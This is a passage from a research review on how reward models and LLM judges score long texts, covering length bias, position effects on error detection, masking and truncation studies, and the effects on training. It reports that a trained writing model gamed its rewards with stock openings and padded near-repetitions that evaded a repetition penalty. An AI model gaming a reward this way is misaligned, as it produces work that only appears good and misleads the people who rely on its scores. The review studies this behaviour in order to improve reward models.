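| Dataset | Mean tokens per text | Accuracy from shortest to longest quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VerifyBench (long reasoning) | 3,053 | Generally falls |
| WritingPreferenceBench (creative writing) | 3,509 | No decline, some judges improve |
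| MA (medical reviews) | 4,764 | No clear pattern |
| RealDeepResearch (research reports) | 10,131 | Generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench (research reports) | 18,013 | Highest around the second quarter |
| SurGE (scientific surveys) | 28,758 | Generally falls |

The effect of length differs across these tasks. Accuracy fell on long reasoning but not on creative writing of similar length. A longer proof has more steps to check, while a longer story may give the judge more evidence of the writer's skill.

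Creative writing was also hard because the judges often disagreed with the experts even when the order of the responses didn't change their choice. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that chose a different response after the swap got half a point for the pair. GPT-4o-mini did this on 79% of the creative-writing pairs and scored 51%, while Kimi-K2.6 did it on only 11% and scored 56%. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o-mini was right on about 55% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same, and Kimi-K2.6 on about 57%, so removing the order effect would barely have improved their agreement with the experts.

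One failure involved an omission rather than a false statement. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and general background but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Tests that insert errors into a response would not reveal this weakness, because an omission has no position in the text.

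Judges also struggle with much shorter answers when the comparison is close. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LFQA-E*, collected 7,323 comparisons of paragraph-length answers to exam and Reddit questions. They made the choice difficult by pairing human answers with similar marks or votes and taking the other answers from models of similar ability. Experts compared the answers with a reference and could declare a tie.

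A separate group of experts agreed with the labels 79.9% of the time. The best model in the main results, o1-mini, scored 60.9%, and GPT-5 scored 62.5% in a further comparison. The Skywork classifier from the matched insertion test scored 54.0%, compared with 68.2% on Long-form RewardBench, even though the answers were shorter. Part of the difference comes from ties, which classifiers rarely produce. Even GPT-4o recognised only 9% of the ties in English and 15% in Chinese. The result also shows that closely matched answers can be harder to compare than long ones.

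### Separating length preference from accuracy

A reward model's length preference can raise or lower its score on any of these benchmarks. The table shows four pairs of responses that differ in length by 1,000 tokens, scored by a hypothetical classifier that adds one point per 1,000 tokens to its estimate of quality. A positive number means the chosen response scores higher.

| Pair | Estimated difference in quality | Longer response | Difference in score | Difference if the lengths were reversed |
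| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.8 | Chosen | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | Chosen | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| C | −0.2 | Chosen | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| D | +0.6 | Rejected | −0.4 | +1.6 |

If the classifier judged by quality alone, it would rank A and D correctly and get 50%. The length bonus makes it rank B and C correctly but D incorrectly, which raises its accuracy to 75%. If the lengths were reversed, it would rank only D correctly and its accuracy would be 25%. The classifier's ability to recognise quality is the same in all three cases.

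Long-form RewardBench resembles the 75% case because its chosen responses are longer on average than its rejected ones. They are 33% to 55% longer on the four tasks that language models labelled, but only 5% longer on reasoning, where correctness decided the label. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favoured longer responses when labelling. Huang and colleagues argue that detail matters in long answers, so the longer response may be better. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper doesn't report a score for a rule that always picks the longer response.

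*LFQA-E* includes a rule based only on length, which agreed with the experts 42.8% of the time in English and 52.6% in Chinese. The Skywork classifier scored 54.4% in English and 53.6% in Chinese, so in Chinese it beat the length rule by only one percentage point.

Some newer reward models seem to prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five classifiers on school mathematics, comparing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a short version (about 171 words) and a long version (about 477 words) of a correct answer. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. The older DeBERTa was near chance with the short version but usually preferred the long one to the wrong answer. Several newer models did worse with the long version, sometimes preferring the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference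 for length, and apparently overcorrected.

This result alone could mean that the newer models are less able to recognise a correct answer in a longer text. To check, the researchers identified the direction in each model's internal representation that separates verbose correct answers from concise ones, and removed it. This narrowed the gap between the two versions without lowering accuracy on the concise answers, which favours length preference as the explanation, at least for answers of a few hundred words.

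Testers can largely remove the effect of length preference by comparing only responses of similar length, as Zarei and colleagues did with summaries. They can then see whether accuracy itself changes with length. *SERL* (2025), a method for training language models to judge their own responses, similarly accepts a comparison only if the lengths are close enough. A strict limit discards many pairs, however, and the remaining ones may not be typical.

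A regression can keep all the pairs. Let the label be +1 if response 1 is the better one and −1 if response 2 is, and measure lengths in thousands of tokens:

P(reward model prefers response 1) = σ(a × label + b × length difference + c × label × average length)

The length difference is response 1's length minus response 2's, and the average length is the mean of the two. The coefficient *b* measures length preference. A negative *c* means the reward model becomes less accurate as both responses get longer. For two responses of equal length L, the estimated accuracy is σ(a + cL), whatever the value of *b*.

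Suppose *a* is 0.85, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is zero. The reward model would then rank 70% of equal-length pairs correctly, 79% when the chosen response is 1,000 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 59% when it is 1,000 tokens shorter. If every chosen response were 467 tokens longer, the average difference in Long-form RewardBench, the model's accuracy would be 75%, so the benchmark would overstate the model's accuracy on equal-length pairs by 5 points.

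Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark that ranks language models by a judge's comparisons, has a built-in correction that adds response length as a variable to a Bradley-Terry model. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied it to a model trained with a new method of length control. The correction lowered the model's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3, although the responses and the judge's decisions were the same. It adjusts the score of the model that wrote the responses, but the same approach works for measuring a reward model.

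Neither method determines how much credit a longer response deserves. If length often comes with useful detail, correcting for it can remove some of the quality that the benchmark is supposed to measure. When developers correct the reward model itself, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that accuracy on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy towards another bias, such as overconfidence. They surveyed 30 published corrections for reward-model biases and found none with enough reported evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

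## What masking and truncation reveal about the causes

Some researchers have looked for the causes of position effects by hiding part of the text from a trained classifier, and others by training classifiers on only part of each response. One classifier stayed about as accurate when most of its input was hidden, starting from the front, while others did about as well as usual after training on only the first 40% of each response. These results are compatible because the two responses in an ordinary pair differ throughout, so either the beginning or the end is enough to rank them. Neither experiment tests whether a classifier detects a single wrong sentence.

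### How a classifier turns text into one number

Current reward models are mostly transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A sequence classifier of this type computes its score in four steps:

1. It splits the prompt and response into tokens, adds an end marker, and turns every token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers.
2. In each layer, every token takes a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. This operation is attention, and its weights add up to 1. A rule called causal masking prevents tokens from using anything that comes later.
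3. The layer adds the result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, which is known as a residual connection. It then processes each vector separately.
4. After the last layer, a linear layer multiplies the end marker's vector by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is the score.

Only the end marker can attend to the entire text. Tokens on the first page, for example, can't reflect a contradiction on the last page. An error can lower the score only by changing the end marker's vector, either directly or through the tokens in between.

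A single vector can hold only limited detail. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that some different texts produce almost identical vectors at the last token once they are long enough. The proof covers only texts that differ in a repeated final token, not texts that differ by a false sentence, but rounding can cause a similar problem for any small difference. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 0.0625. If a planted error changed a score in that range by only 0.02, a classifier that outputs bf16 numbers would usually give the same score to the versions with and without the error.

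### Which positions does the architecture favour?

Several theoretical papers calculate how much each token can influence the last one. The table shows how much each token in a four-token text contributes to the fourth token's final vector, assuming that each token attends equally to itself and every token before it.

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
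| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual connection | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

With two layers of attention, token 1 contributes the most because tokens 2, 3 and 4 absorbed some of it in the first layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

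Residual connections preserve more of the last token's own vector, which produces the U-shape in the bottom row. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this shape for networks with random weights and finds it in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The shape persisted after training, so it could contribute to position effects in trained models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of positional encodings, which represent how far apart tokens are and can increase the influence of recent ones. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections.

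These theories fit GPT-4o's weakness in the middle of a response better than the Skywork classifier's advantage on late errors. In the bottom row of the table, token 4 has extra influence because it is the last token. In a reward model, the last token is usually the end marker, which has no content. Among the other three tokens, influence falls from 26% to 16%, so an early error should affect the score more than a late one. Positional encodings that favour recent tokens could reverse this pattern.

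Huan and Yuan (2026) caution in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that causal masking and residual connections don't always produce a dip in the middle. In their analysis, a bias towards the end also requires an output or task that gives the end extra weight.

Changing a high-influence token changes the output a lot, but the change could be in the wrong direction, so high influence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and task performance for future work. GPT-4o is almost certainly a transformer with causal masking too, so these general features of the architecture can't by themselves explain why its pattern differs from the classifier's.

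Position effects can also arise without causal masking. Embedding models, like classifiers, reduce a text to one vector. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites a study of embedding models that let every token use the text on both sides of it. In that study, changes at the start of a text affected the vector more than identical changes in the middle or at the end.

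### Hiding the beginning of the input

Zang trained a classifier on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between an assistant's replies in conversations. He split each test input (the prompt and one response) into ten equal parts and hid them one after another, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the input was hidden, then dropped sharply. He concluded that classifiers focus too much on later tokens and proposed interaction distillation as a remedy.

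The truncation experiment shows that the last fifth of the input was enough to rank most pairs about as well as usual. It does not show that the reason is the one Zang gives, that causal masking prevents the classifier from using preceding tokens. Causal masking hides later tokens from earlier ones, and the end marker can attend to the whole input. Wu and colleagues' proof even predicts that causal masking creates a bias toward earlier tokens.

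The hidden part also includes the prompt. If the prompt has P tokens and the response has R, hiding a share m of the input hides this share of the response (or none of it, if the result is negative):

(m × (P + R) − P) / R

| Prompt | Response | Share of the response hidden when 80% of the input is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240 tokens | 60 tokens | 0% |
| 100 tokens | 100 tokens | 60% |
| 50 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 80% |

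In a conversation like the one in the first row, the classifier would still see the complete response, so its accuracy would show how little it needs the prompt, but not whether position within the response matters.

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, also trained a classifier on HH-RLHF, but hid only the prompt. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full prompt, 71.9% with half of it hidden, 68.5% with 90% hidden and 61.8% with 97% hidden. Much of the stability in Zang's experiment could therefore come from hiding prompts that the classifier barely uses. In one example, Dou and colleagues changed the prompt so that a good response no longer suited it, and the response's score rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

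Both papers also use attention weights as evidence, but these are hard to interpret. In Dou and colleagues' classifier, 33% to 49% of the attention went to a marker at the start of the input and 27% to 40% to a marker after the prompt, depending on the layer. The prompt itself received 5% to 22% and the response 6% to 20%. Overall, the response got no more attention than the prompt, even though the classifier did not need most of the prompt. Attention to a marker can also be an indirect use of the text, because the marker after the prompt may already hold information from the prompt, picked up in earlier layers.

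Zang found that attention rose abruptly towards the end of inputs that the classifier misjudged, and more steadily in those it judged correctly. Too much attention to late tokens could cause the mistakes, or difficult pairs might produce both the abrupt rise and the mistakes.

### Training on the beginning of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) removed the end of each response in the training data, instead of the beginning. They trained classifiers based on Gemma-2B, a small open model, and tested them on the original RewardBench.

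| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Training on only the first 40% of each response lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, and on the RLHFlow data it raised accuracy by almost 4 points. The result also held on SHP, where people wrote the responses, so it isn't limited to text from language models.

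Accuracy on individual sections of RewardBench changed more than the overall scores did. Training on the first 40% of each Skywork response lowered accuracy on the chat section from 81% to 70% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81%. Training on the first half of each RLHFlow response raised accuracy on reasoning from 60% to 84%. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise from the training data. The differences could also come from variation between training runs, which can't be checked with only one score per setting.

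The paper concludes that the differences between good and bad responses are concentrated in the early tokens. Its results show that a classifier can tell them apart from the beginning alone, but the end might be enough too. Supporting the conclusion would require a comparison with classifiers trained only on the end of each response, which the paper doesn't include.

Another of their experiments illustrates the difference. They trained separate classifiers on UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and apparently shortened the test responses as well. Suppose that each tenth of a response is equally informative, and that the evidence from different tenths is independent. A classifier that reads k tenths would then have this accuracy:

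accuracy = Φ(z × √k)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z measures how much evidence one tenth provides. Setting z to 0.54 matches the measured accuracy for the first tenth.

| Part of the response | Measured accuracy, average of four labels | Predicted if evidence is evenly spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 10% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| First 20% | 79.5% | 78% |
| First 30% | 85.5% | 82% |
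| First 40% | 87% | 86% |
| First 50% | 88% | 89% |
| All | 88% | 96% |

Up to the halfway point, accuracy rose about as fast as it would if the evidence were evenly spread. The main sign that the evidence is concentrated early is therefore that accuracy stopped improving after that. The second half may contain little new information, but inconsistent labels may also have kept the classifiers from improving further. Training on the second half alone would help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy would stay near 88% if the evidence were evenly spread, and would be much lower if it were concentrated at the beginning.

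On truthfulness, these classifiers were 81% accurate with the first fifth of each response and 85% accurate with all of it. Unless most false statements come early, the classifiers were probably relying less on finding them than on signs of a careful or careless answer, such as its style, which are visible from the start.

Qi and colleagues also examined a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy differed from its starting version mostly in the early tokens, and the differences shrank as the response continued. This fits their idea of early concentration. However, the preceding text strongly constrains what comes next, so two models continuing the same response may make similar predictions even if later tokens matter just as much for quality.

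### Ranking ordinary pairs and noticing one error

A classifier can do well in both kinds of experiment and still miss most early errors. For example, it might split a response into ten parts, rate each part, and add up the ratings with weights that rise from 1/55 for the first part to 10/55 for the last. The table shows the difference in score between a better and a worse response.

| Pair | What the classifier sees | Difference in score |
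| --- | --- | --- |
| Better by one point in every part | Everything | 1.00 |
| Better by one point in every part | Last two parts | 0.35 |
| Better by one point in every part | First four parts | 0.18 |
| One error worth one point in the first part | Everything | 0.02 |
| One error worth one point in the last part | Everything | 0.18 |

The classifier ranks the ordinary pair correctly from either end. But if unrelated differences between two copies change the score by around 0.05, they will often outweigh an error in the first part but almost never one in the last. Qi and colleagues' experiment is even easier, because it retrains the classifiers on the shortened responses.

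A classifier that gave all ten parts equal weight would also rank the ordinary pair correctly from the last two parts, with a difference of 0.20. Zang's result is therefore consistent with a classifier that detects early and late errors equally well.

Huang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy on late errors to training pairs that differ mostly in the later part, "as the former part is the instruction". The instruction is the prompt, which both responses share. Sharing a prompt can explain why classifiers neglect it, as Dou and colleagues found, but not why they would notice errors better at the end of a response than at its start.

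Qi and colleagues' results count against a stronger version of this explanation, in which the two responses start out alike and differ mainly near the end. If so, training on only the first 40% should have lowered accuracy considerably. The Skywork result is especially relevant because the classifier in the insertion test was almost certainly trained on that dataset, which has the same developer and version number.

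Huang and colleagues' explanation could still be right if classifiers learn which part of the input matters. Suppose responses fill the last third of a typical training input. A classifier that learned to rely on this third would use all of a short response that follows a long conversation. But with a 50-token prompt and an 8,000-token response, it would neglect almost the first two-thirds of the response.

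Huang and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy changed relatively little with length. This fits a region that covers a fixed share of the input better than one that covers a fixed number of tokens, such as the last 500. If the number of tokens were fixed, more errors would fall outside the region as responses grew, and accuracy would drop steeply.

### Generative judges and the middle of the input

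GPT-4o's weakness in the middle resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, which Nelson Liu and colleagues described in 2023. They gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 was much less accurate when the document was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end.

Newer models have largely overcome this problem, at least in similar tests. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 documents and 500 questions per language, placing the relevant document at five positions. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions.

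| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so gaps of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. The direction of position effects also varies. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) cites studies in which some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, with the bias changing as the text grows.

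Position effects can reappear when the task is harder than finding a fact. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with solutions, three of four newer models were about as accurate in both positions, even at 64,000 tokens. When it consisted of problems without solutions, all four did much worse in the middle, even at 8,000 tokens:

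| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle | Copies in the middle and at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. Part of the difficulty was probably working out which problem to answer. Among five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the problem to be answered was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. A false sentence in a report is also surrounded by similar-looking text, so a judge might have comparable trouble singling it out. This evidence is indirect, however, because the models weren't looking for errors.

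Noticing an error that nobody has pointed out generally takes more work than finding a fact. A response of 8,000 tokens has about 400 sentences of 20 tokens each. Finding a given fact takes 400 comparisons, one between each sentence and the question. Finding a false statement requires checking every sentence against what the model learned in training. Finding a contradiction may require comparing every sentence with every other, which makes 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs.

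Knowing what to look for before reading also helps. When McCammon asked models to locate quotations of two to five sentences in a transcript, putting the quotation before the transcript rather than after it raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points in one text format. Causal masking lets the transcript's tokens use the quotation only if it comes first. A judge looking for unknown errors has no equivalent of the quotation to read first.

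The benchmark of financial documents allows a rough comparison between finding errors and finding facts. Qwen3-14B's F1 score for finding errors was 8 to 10 points lower in the middle of a document than at either end. Most of the documents were Chinese, and the gaps Li and colleagues found for finding facts in Chinese were only 4.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for Qwen3-32B. This suggests that errors can still be harder to notice in the middle when facts are no longer harder to find there. But the financial documents were often very long, and the two studies used different measures, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

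### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Existing results don't show why the Skywork classifier did better on late errors. Variations on the matched insertion test could help, because each possible cause would produce a different result.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the score from the end marker | Train another classifier on the same pairs, but compute its score from the average of all tokens' vectors | The late-error advantage shrinks |
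| Differences late in the training responses | Train one copy of a model on pairs that differ only in the first third, and another on pairs that differ only in the last third | Each copy is most accurate where its training pairs differed |
| Reliance on the last part of the input | Put a long, irrelevant conversation before the same prompt and response | Accuracy on early errors rises |
| Dilution by the surrounding text | Cut both copies down to the paragraph with the inserted passage | Accuracy becomes high at every original depth |

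Adding irrelevant conversation before the response is a particularly useful test because extra text would normally make judging harder. If a classifier relies on the last third of its input, adding 8,000 tokens of conversation before a 4,000-token response would put the whole response in that third. Accuracy on errors early in the response should then improve, even though the input is three times as long.

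Cutting each copy down to the paragraph that contains the error would also test whether the early errors were harder to detect. If the classifier still missed them without the surrounding text, the cause would be the errors themselves rather than their position.

Researchers could give a generative judge the same response and planted error with two instructions, one to check a specific claim, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, and one to find any errors. If accuracy fell for errors in the middle of the response under both instructions, the judge would have trouble using information there. If it fell only under the general instruction, that would mean the judge can use the passage when told what to check, but often fails to check it on its own.

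## Training on long outputs with an uneven reward

If a reward model catches late errors more reliably than early ones, training should discourage late errors more strongly. This follows from how the training algorithms work but hasn't been tested directly. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by error position but didn't train a policy with either of their two models. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) and *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to write long texts but didn't measure where the trained policies' errors fell.

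### From accuracy to training pressure

Suppose a policy writes two copies of a report that differ in one sentence, which is true in one copy and false in the other. A reward model with pairwise accuracy *a* at that position prefers the sound copy with probability a and the flawed copy with probability 1 − a. Its net preference for the sound copy is:

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

If a reward model's accuracy were, for illustration, 60% on early errors and 90% on late ones, the net preference against the error would be 0.2 for early errors and 0.8 for late ones, so training would push four times as hard against late errors. An accuracy of 50% would give no pressure, and anything lower would train the policy to make the error.

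The fourfold figure holds only if every comparison changes the policy by the same amount, early and late errors are equally common, and nothing else differs between the responses. The reward model must also be as accurate on the policy's own mistakes as on the errors in the test.

How far the first assumption holds depends on the algorithm. Wu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and turns each score into an advantage:

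advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In a group of two, the advantages always have the same size and opposite signs, however close the scores are, so the assumption holds. In larger groups, the size of the score difference also matters. If the score difference is normally distributed with the same spread at both positions, accuracies of 60% and 90% correspond to average differences of 0.25 and 1.28 standard deviations. The pressure on late errors would then be about five times as strong.

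Weaker pressure mainly slows learning. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of writing a certain false sentence. Under a basic policy-gradient update, reducing that chance to 5% would take four times as many updates for an early sentence as for a late one. With unlimited training, both early and late errors would almost disappear.

Many developers also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting version, which stops the improvement earlier. If the net preference is the difference in reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy has these odds of making the error:

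new odds = old odds × e^(−(2a − 1)/β)

With a KL penalty weight β of 0.4 and an original error rate of 10%, the rate settles at 6.3% for early errors and 1.5% for late ones. Wu and colleagues removed this penalty and ran 150 training steps, so in their case how quickly each error rate falls would matter more than where it settles.

An uneven reward is most harmful when an error has some other benefit. For example, a vivid but false detail might earn 0.3 from a separate reward for style. Near the end of a response, where the penalty for the error is 0.8, the detail has a net value of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and training removes it. Near the beginning, where the penalty is 0.2, its net value is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, and training makes it more common.

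### One score for thousands of tokens

A single score for a response doesn't show which passage caused it. Standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a 5,000-token report scores badly because of one 20-token sentence, the update also makes the other 4,980 tokens less likely.

The policy can still learn to avoid the false sentence from many samples. Correct passages appear in both high-scoring and low-scoring responses, so their rewards and penalties tend to cancel out, while the false sentence appears more often in low-scoring ones. Other differences between responses add noise. If the noise is the same for early and late errors, an effect a quarter as large needs 4² = 16 times as many responses to be equally clear.

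Early errors may also be penalized somewhat indirectly, because later text builds on them. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) splits long answers into small, verifiable units. Its experiments changed the earlier part of an answer and compared what followed with the same model's original text at the same position. The correctness of the earlier text strongly affected that of the later text.

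Suppose an early error makes one additional late error 30 percentage points more likely. The pressure against the early error is then 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, about half the pressure against a late error instead of a quarter. The pressure against a wrong date in the introduction would still be only 0.2 if nothing later depended on that date.

### Where errors fall in long outputs

Models make errors unevenly across a long response, whichever reward model trained them. The same study found that models were more accurate early in a long answer than late. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) finds that unsupported statements in long summaries of long documents are more common in the last part, and tries ways of reducing them there.

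Stories may follow a different pattern. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that consistency errors grew roughly in proportion to a story's length, so the number per thousand words stayed about the same. If stories became steadily less consistent as they went on, doubling the length should more than double the errors. This is only indirect evidence about where errors occur, though, because it compares whole stories of different lengths.

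GPT-5 with reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories of more than 6,000 words in about 91% of cases, while GPT-4o never wrote more than 3,000. A reward that subtracted a point for every contradiction would favour the shorter stories, even if they left the plot unfinished.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes three reasons why longer answers might be less accurate. Early errors may lead to later ones, the model may make more errors as the preceding text grows, or it may run out of reliable facts and use doubtful ones. The best reward would depend on the cause. If early errors lead to later ones, catching the early ones is especially valuable. If the model runs out of reliable facts, a strong penalty on late errors could train it to stop sooner.

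If a trained policy makes most of its errors near the end of its responses, that is weak evidence that its reward model missed late errors. The policy may have made even more late errors before training, so researchers would have to compare error rates at each position before and after training.

### Training a policy to write 14,000 tokens

LongWriter-Zero is the clearest example of reinforcement learning on very long prose. Wu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, gave it further training on books and reports, and then used GRPO with outputs of up to 14,000 tokens. Three rewards, each normalised within its group and then averaged, determined the advantage:

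- A writing reward came from a model trained on human-labelled preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
- A length reward compared the response with a word range that another language model had predicted for the prompt.
- A format reward checked the structure and penalised repetition.

The length reward is 1 inside the target range and proportional to the response's length below it. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so a 1,350-word response gets 0.5.

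Training worked well by overall measures. LongWriter-Zero reached an Elo rating of 1447 on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing tasks, compared with 1343 for both DeepSeek-R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B. Supervised training on long examples from the same starting point reached only 971. Qwen2.5-72B judged the responses for these ratings and was also the base of the writing reward model, so the two may score responses in similar ways. GPT-4.1 and human judges also preferred LongWriter-Zero's responses to those of the models they compared it with.

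The policy also learned to exploit its rewards. It sometimes opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which reliably scored well, and added sophisticated words needlessly. To reach the target length, it repeated passages with slight changes that avoided the repetition penalty. This is a real case of a fault with a competing benefit, because padding increased the length reward while any loss of quality affected only the other two parts of the advantage.

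The stock openings show that a whole-response reward can shape the first few words of a long text, but not that the reward model would detect a false statement there. Detecting a factual error is a different task from recognizing a pleasing phrase. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their writing reward does not cover detailed factual accuracy.

Sun and colleagues came closer to a direct test, apparently by coincidence. They built ReARTeR's process reward model from what seems to be the same Skywork classifier that Huang and colleagues found to be better at late errors. The process reward model was also less accurate on early steps, although that could be due to its training labels. Its scores helped determine which reasoning steps to rewrite when collecting training data for a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. But Sun and colleagues reported results only for the policy's final answers, not for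 where its mistakes occurred.

A direct experiment would need a reward with a known weakness. Researchers could start with a task where a program can find every error, then build two rewards from that program. One would ignore three quarters of the errors in the first third of a response, and the other would ignore three quarters of those in the last third. If uneven rewards shift errors as predicted, two copies of a policy, each trained with one of these rewards, would end up with more errors in the third where their reward ignored most of them.

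### Improving the reward model

Several methods might make rewards for long text more reliable, but their published tests did not vary the position of an error.

| Method | What the tests measured | Results by length? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on longer pairs | Overall accuracy on long responses | By length of training responses only |
| Short-to-long data and consistency training | Accuracy on long inputs | By context length |
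| Interaction distillation | Overall accuracy on general benchmarks, policy win rates | No |
| Preference pairs for segments | Quality of the policy's writing | By requested output length |
| Extra reward before the first error | Policy's accuracy in mathematics | No |
| Looking ahead | Accuracy of final answers | No |

The simplest method is to train on longer preference pairs. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this helped generative judges but hardly changed sequence classifiers. They created the instructions by back-translation, giving a language model an existing text and having it write an instruction that the text could answer. They then generated and labelled responses as they had for their benchmark.

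For the same number of pairs, longer responses give a judge more training text, so part of the gain may come from the amount of training. Judges based on Qwen also clearly outperformed those based on Llama. For classifiers, longer pairs may not address the cause of a position effect. If a classifier gives too little weight to early text because its training pairs mostly differ later on, it needs pairs that differ early, whatever their length.

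*LongRM* tackles a problem with labels. Even strong language models make unreliable judgements on very long inputs, so their labels for long training examples can't be trusted. The short-to-long method has three steps:

1. Find the parts of a long context that matter for judging the responses, and remove the rest.
2. Ask a strong model to judge the responses using only this shortened context.
3. Put the removed parts back, and train on the full context with the judgement from step 2.

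A further stage trains the judge to give verdicts that match its explanations. Several existing reward models score each response separately and generate an explanation for each score. The explanation behind the score with the most agreement becomes the preferred training example, and explanations behind outlying scores become rejected ones.

On Long-RewardBench, the two stages raised four judges' average scores from 27–33% to 38–44%. Random choices would score 37.5%, so all four started below chance and the weakest ended only 0.3 points above it. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give usable answers, especially on the longest inputs, where Qwen3-8B rose from 25% to 87%. Training took up to 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs. It barely changed most judges' scores on the original RewardBench, but Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points.

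*LongRM* also shows that a better judge can improve the policy. A language model wrote two responses to each of 4,000 prompts, the trained judge picked one, and the model then trained on the chosen responses. This improved its performance on long-context tasks, while training directly on the dataset's own answers made it worse. A judge trained only on short contexts gave little useful guidance.

The same idea could work for long responses. A developer could label which is better, a short passage or its flawed copy, while the difference is easy to see, and then add the same surrounding text to both. The label would stay valid as the response grew. Placing the passage at every depth would give the reward model training pairs that differ early as often as late.

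Zang's interaction distillation changes how a classifier distributes its attention. A small teacher model, DeBERTa, reads the chosen and rejected responses together, and each of its tokens can attend to every other token in both. The classifier still scores each response separately, but an extra term in its training loss rewards it for matching the teacher's attention pattern:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + η × difference between the attention patterns

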